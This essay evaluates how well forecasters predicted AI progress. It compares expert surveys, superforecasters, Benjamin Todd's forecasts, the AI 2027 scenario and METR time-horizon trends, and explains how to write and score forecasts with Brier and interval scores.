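Conditional forecasts escape much of Popper's argument. Mises Wire notes the objection that Karl Marx, one of Popper's targets, described tendencies rather than inevitable events. Someone who forecasts that AI will progress if computing power keeps growing is in a similar position. But the forecaster has to state the condition from the start, or it becomes an excuse for any miss.

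### Errors in both directions

Early predictions about AI mostly expected progress to come too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997. The theorem prediction is harder to score because reasonable judges could disagree about what counts as important. They could disagree, for example, about the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program proved in 1996.

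In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for signs of expertise in 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like those that had already failed. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived yet, so the study couldn't measure accuracy directly, but experts who knew something useful should have agreed with one another more than they did.

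Overconfidence can also be visible before anyone knows the answer. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027, including what share of contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The intervals were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened, even though readers could have answered 0% to 100%.

More recent results are mixed, and they depend on who picks the questions:

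- Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* went back to a survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted dates for 32 milestones. About six years on, it judged their overall view of the pace "just right".
- Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recalls an earlier finding that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks.
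- Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median was 40% and the result 40.7%. On simple computer-use tasks it was 60% against 72.6%, and on a cybersecurity test it was 20 points too low. The same survey was too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, with a forecast of 88% against a result of 81%.
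- AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public claims. By September it had settled five of its 11, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. All four misses were too fast, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The last two results are compatible. The Ledger selects the most attention-grabbing claims by design, and predictions of moderate AI progress rarely attract much attention. In surveys, cautious people answer the same question as everyone else.

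### Todd's scores

Benjamin Todd's review in October 2026 is the fullest recent comparison. Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and gave it forecasts that he describes as formal but rushed. The table shows how accurate they looked at the time of his review.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
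| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours at the end of 2026 | about 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

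The FrontierMath forecast quickly proved too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, expected models to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but they had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He had thought 97% was about right for 2030, so models were more than three years early.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so on a log scale it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

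He may have been too optimistic only about revenue, although the result could still fall within his range. Like most forecasters, he was also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

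The first of two reasons to discount this comparison is its timing. A forecast for December that is too low can be proved wrong in October, if the result has already passed it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. A review in October will therefore find more forecasts that were too low, even if errors in the two directions are equally common. Todd's $225 billion forecast, for example, may turn out to be a large overestimate but can't yet be counted as one.

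The other is that the errors share causes. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rose quickly because models got better at reasoning and at long tasks, and so, to some extent, did revenue. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten misses with a correlation of 0.6 are worth only about 1.6.

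### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters were more wrong about AI's progress in mathematics than about almost anything else. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that 339 experts were more optimistic, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040.

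In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, and Alpöge, working with Claude, also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted it.

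Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have given 2026 a small chance. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance over 30 years would be about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. The panel's 60% by 2040 works out at about 6% a year. These figures are probably too high for the early years, because most people would have expected the chance to start low and rise. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

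Even if a forecaster is perfect, about one in 25 of the events they give a 4% chance will happen. The result still counts heavily against the researchers, because models solved two such problems within three months, along with hundreds of less famous ones. But it is evidence about only one kind of work, in which software can often check the answer. Someone who in 2024 had thought about training on checkable problems had good reason to expect mathematics to advance faster than, say, biology, and could have forecast the two separately.

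### How AI 2027 scored

The AI 2027 scenario is unusual in giving numbers that others can check, and its writers have graded it several times. They found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure averages very different results. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%. The scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%, so models made about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

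The score also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging the categories gave between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The writers preferred the categories because they cared less about computing power than about what models could do with it. That choice is sensible, but they made it after seeing the results.

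In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Todd notes that revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But at the scenario's speed, the 80% time horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and METR had measured only three hours by May. Naam finds a larger gap, putting the scenario's task lengths at 111 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 114 times Google's.

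Even so, Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. He also points out that it described the single course of events its writers thought most likely, not their median forecast. Arrival dates usually have a long tail on the late side, which makes the median later than the most likely date, so events are likely to run somewhat behind a scenario of this kind.

Company forecasts are harder to grade because they are vaguer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The deadline is near, and the recent proofs support the forecast in mathematics. But people could easily disagree about whether an AI has met the standard in "most disciplines", and Anthropic named no test that would settle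 it.

### Cotra's revision and the panel's long dates

Ajeya Cotra faced the same choice between trends that had troubled Todd when forecasting 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra explains that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that the January forecast's median of 24 hours allowed for a faster recent trend. In March, Cotra raised the median to more than 100 hours.

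METR's November figure of about 40 hours lies between the two forecasts. It is at the top of the January range, which now looks better than Cotra thought in March. The revised guess looks too high unless the last weeks of the year bring a large jump. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough. Cotra had also thought METR might be unable to measure such long horizons by the end of the year.

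Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which the institute published in June, reports their answers from April and May. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time would give. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

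The panel's longer forecasts are harder to defend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete by September 2027 even at the long-run pace. The forecast therefore implies a slowdown far larger than anything in METR's data, though experts who expected a slowdown may have had good reasons. Superforecasters said 2028, which puts them ahead of the experts here, whereas the experts were ahead in Todd's comparison.

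The panel's date for artificial general intelligence was later still. The survey defined this as AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Reports often leave out this condition, but including it lowers the experts' chance by 2050 from 50% to about 40% (80% of 50%).

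Experts could forecast a date of 2050 without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because one difficult occupation could delay the milestone for years. But they also expected slow progress on a benchmark with a clear trend. Anyone relying on their late dates should ask how much of the delay comes from the milestone's demanding definition and how much from an outdated view of the pace.

### Writing down a forecast

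Forecasters who give only a median leave out much of what they think. In August the three AI Futures forecasters each gave a distribution for when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
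| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They share a model and much of their evidence. They nearly agree on how soon the milestone could come, but differ by 40 years on how late it could come. Anyone planning for a slow outcome would need the last column far more than the middle one.

The group also explains why its forecasts change. Most of the reasons *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives for earlier dates in April concern the measured pace, including a cut in Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But one reason was that Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the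 change in his median. Later readers can check the doubling time against METR's data, but they will need other evidence to judge what time horizon an automated coder needs.

A complete forecast of pace might look like this. The numbers are an illustration, based on METR's November figure of about 40 hours.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | METR's 50% time horizon for the best publicly released model, on the tasks METR used in November 2026 |
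| Date | November 30, 2027 |
| Trend window | 80% weight on the recent pace (3.6 months per doubling), 20% on the long-run pace (seven months) |
| Median | 320 hours |
| 80% range | 70 to 1,500 hours |
| Chance of a stall | 13% that the horizon is below 80 hours |
| Chance of a speed-up | 28% that it is above 640 hours |
| Early sign | No model above 60 hours by the end of May 2027 |

Over 12 months, the recent pace would give 3.3 doublings and the long-run pace 1.7. The weighted average is 3.0 doublings, which would raise 40 hours to 320. The range comes from the random-walk error formula, which gives a standard deviation of 1.7 doublings with 24 months of history and the earlier worked example's volatility of 0.4 doublings a month.

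The range is useful even though it covers a factor of more than 20, because the same calculation gives less than a 5% chance that the horizon won't rise at all. Someone who wants a narrower range should say what extra evidence justifies it.

The stall and the speed-up have exact limits so that nobody can argue later about whether they happened. In this example, a stall means less than one doubling in a year, and a speed-up means more than four. The probabilities of both come from the same formula as the range. Someone with other evidence, such as signs that AI is speeding up AI research, could raise the probability of a speed-up without changing the median.

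The forecaster should also decide in advance how much the early sign would matter. Suppose models would fail to pass 60 hours by May in 80% of stalls, but in only 15% of other cases. If they did fail, the chance of a stall would rise from 13% to

(0.13 × 0.80) / (0.13 × 0.80 + 0.87 × 0.15) = 44%

Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to dismiss a bad result as noise or to panic over it.

A final clause should cover what happens if METR changes its tasks or cannot measure a horizon of 1,500 hours. For example, METR might report only that a model exceeds 700 hours, which would settle the question about a speed-up but would not be enough to score the range. The forecast could say that in such a case only the questions with a clear answer count.

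### Scoring the result

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Todd gave the mathematics milestone a 7% chance and it was reached, so the forecast scores (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If no model had solved such a problem by the deadline, Todd would have scored less than 0.01.

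For a range, forecasters can use an interval score. If the range runs from l to u, the forecaster gives it a probability of 1 − α, and the result is x, then

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the range)

A wider range worsens the forecaster's score, and a miss worsens it much more. Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours ran from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so it was a 60% interval. The probability left outside the range, α, is therefore 0.4, and the penalty rate for a miss is 2/0.4, or five. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure both the width and the miss in doublings. The range from 15 to 40 hours spans 1.4 doublings, which is the whole score if the result falls inside it. A result of 60 hours would be 0.58 doublings above the top, giving a score of 1.4 + 5 × 0.58, or 4.3.

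The table compares Cotra's range with three invented ones, each also a 60% interval, for four possible results at the end of the year.

| Range | 25 hours | 40 hours | 60 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 hours (Cotra) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 20 to 30 hours | 0.6 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 10 to 100 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 to 150 hours | 7.6 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If METR's figure of about 40 hours stands, Cotra's range has the best score of the four. At 60 hours, it would score worse than the very wide range. Cotra's revised forecast of more than 100 hours can't go in the table because it has no upper limit or stated probability.

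Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the range they believe, whereas a rule that counted only hits would give a perfect score to a range from zero to infinity. Raising the top of a 60% interval by a small amount adds that amount to the penalty for width, and reduces the penalty for a miss by five times as much whenever the result is higher. If the chance of a higher result is 20%, the expected reduction is 5 × 20%, which exactly cancels the added width. If the chance is greater, the top should go up, and if it is smaller, the top should come down. The best range therefore ends at the forecaster's real 80th percentile.

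Judging a score also requires a baseline. The simplest is a mechanical rule, such as extending METR's long-run trend with an error range based on past data. A forecaster who can't beat that rule over many questions is adding little, however good their explanations are.

### Why one bad year is weak evidence about the next

Telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes many questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but scores varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

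Questions about AI's pace are worse for judging forecasters because forecasts about it tend to be wrong together. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that forecasters have a lasting bias, in which case they underestimate the pace in 80% of years, or no bias, in which case they underestimate it in half of years. The chance that they will underestimate it next year is then 65%. If they do, the chance of a lasting bias rises from 50% to 62%, but the chance that they will underestimate the pace again the year after rises only to 68%.

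Suppose the same person counts ten missed questions from that year as ten separate pieces of evidence. The apparent chance of a lasting bias rises to 99%, but if one new training method caused all ten misses, nearly all of that confidence is unjustified.

Forecasters also learn, so the errors in a review are often ones they have already corrected. Readers who correct for them again may overshoot, as Cotra may have done in March. The AI Futures group moved its dates later during 2025, when progress was slower than in its scenario. By April 2026 it was moving them earlier, and in November Lifland and colleagues called the latest acceleration "very unexpected". Anyone who had used the errors of 2025 to adjust forecasts for 2026 would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

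A long run of misses would be stronger evidence, especially if they came from unrelated questions and continued after forecasters had tried to correct them. The recent record partly meets that standard, since experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on several benchmarks before 2025 and again in 2026. That is a fair reason to move a panel's median somewhat earlier if it implies slower progress than every measured trend, but not to adjust a forecast that already assumes the recent pace. The range around either forecast should still allow for progress slower than predicted.
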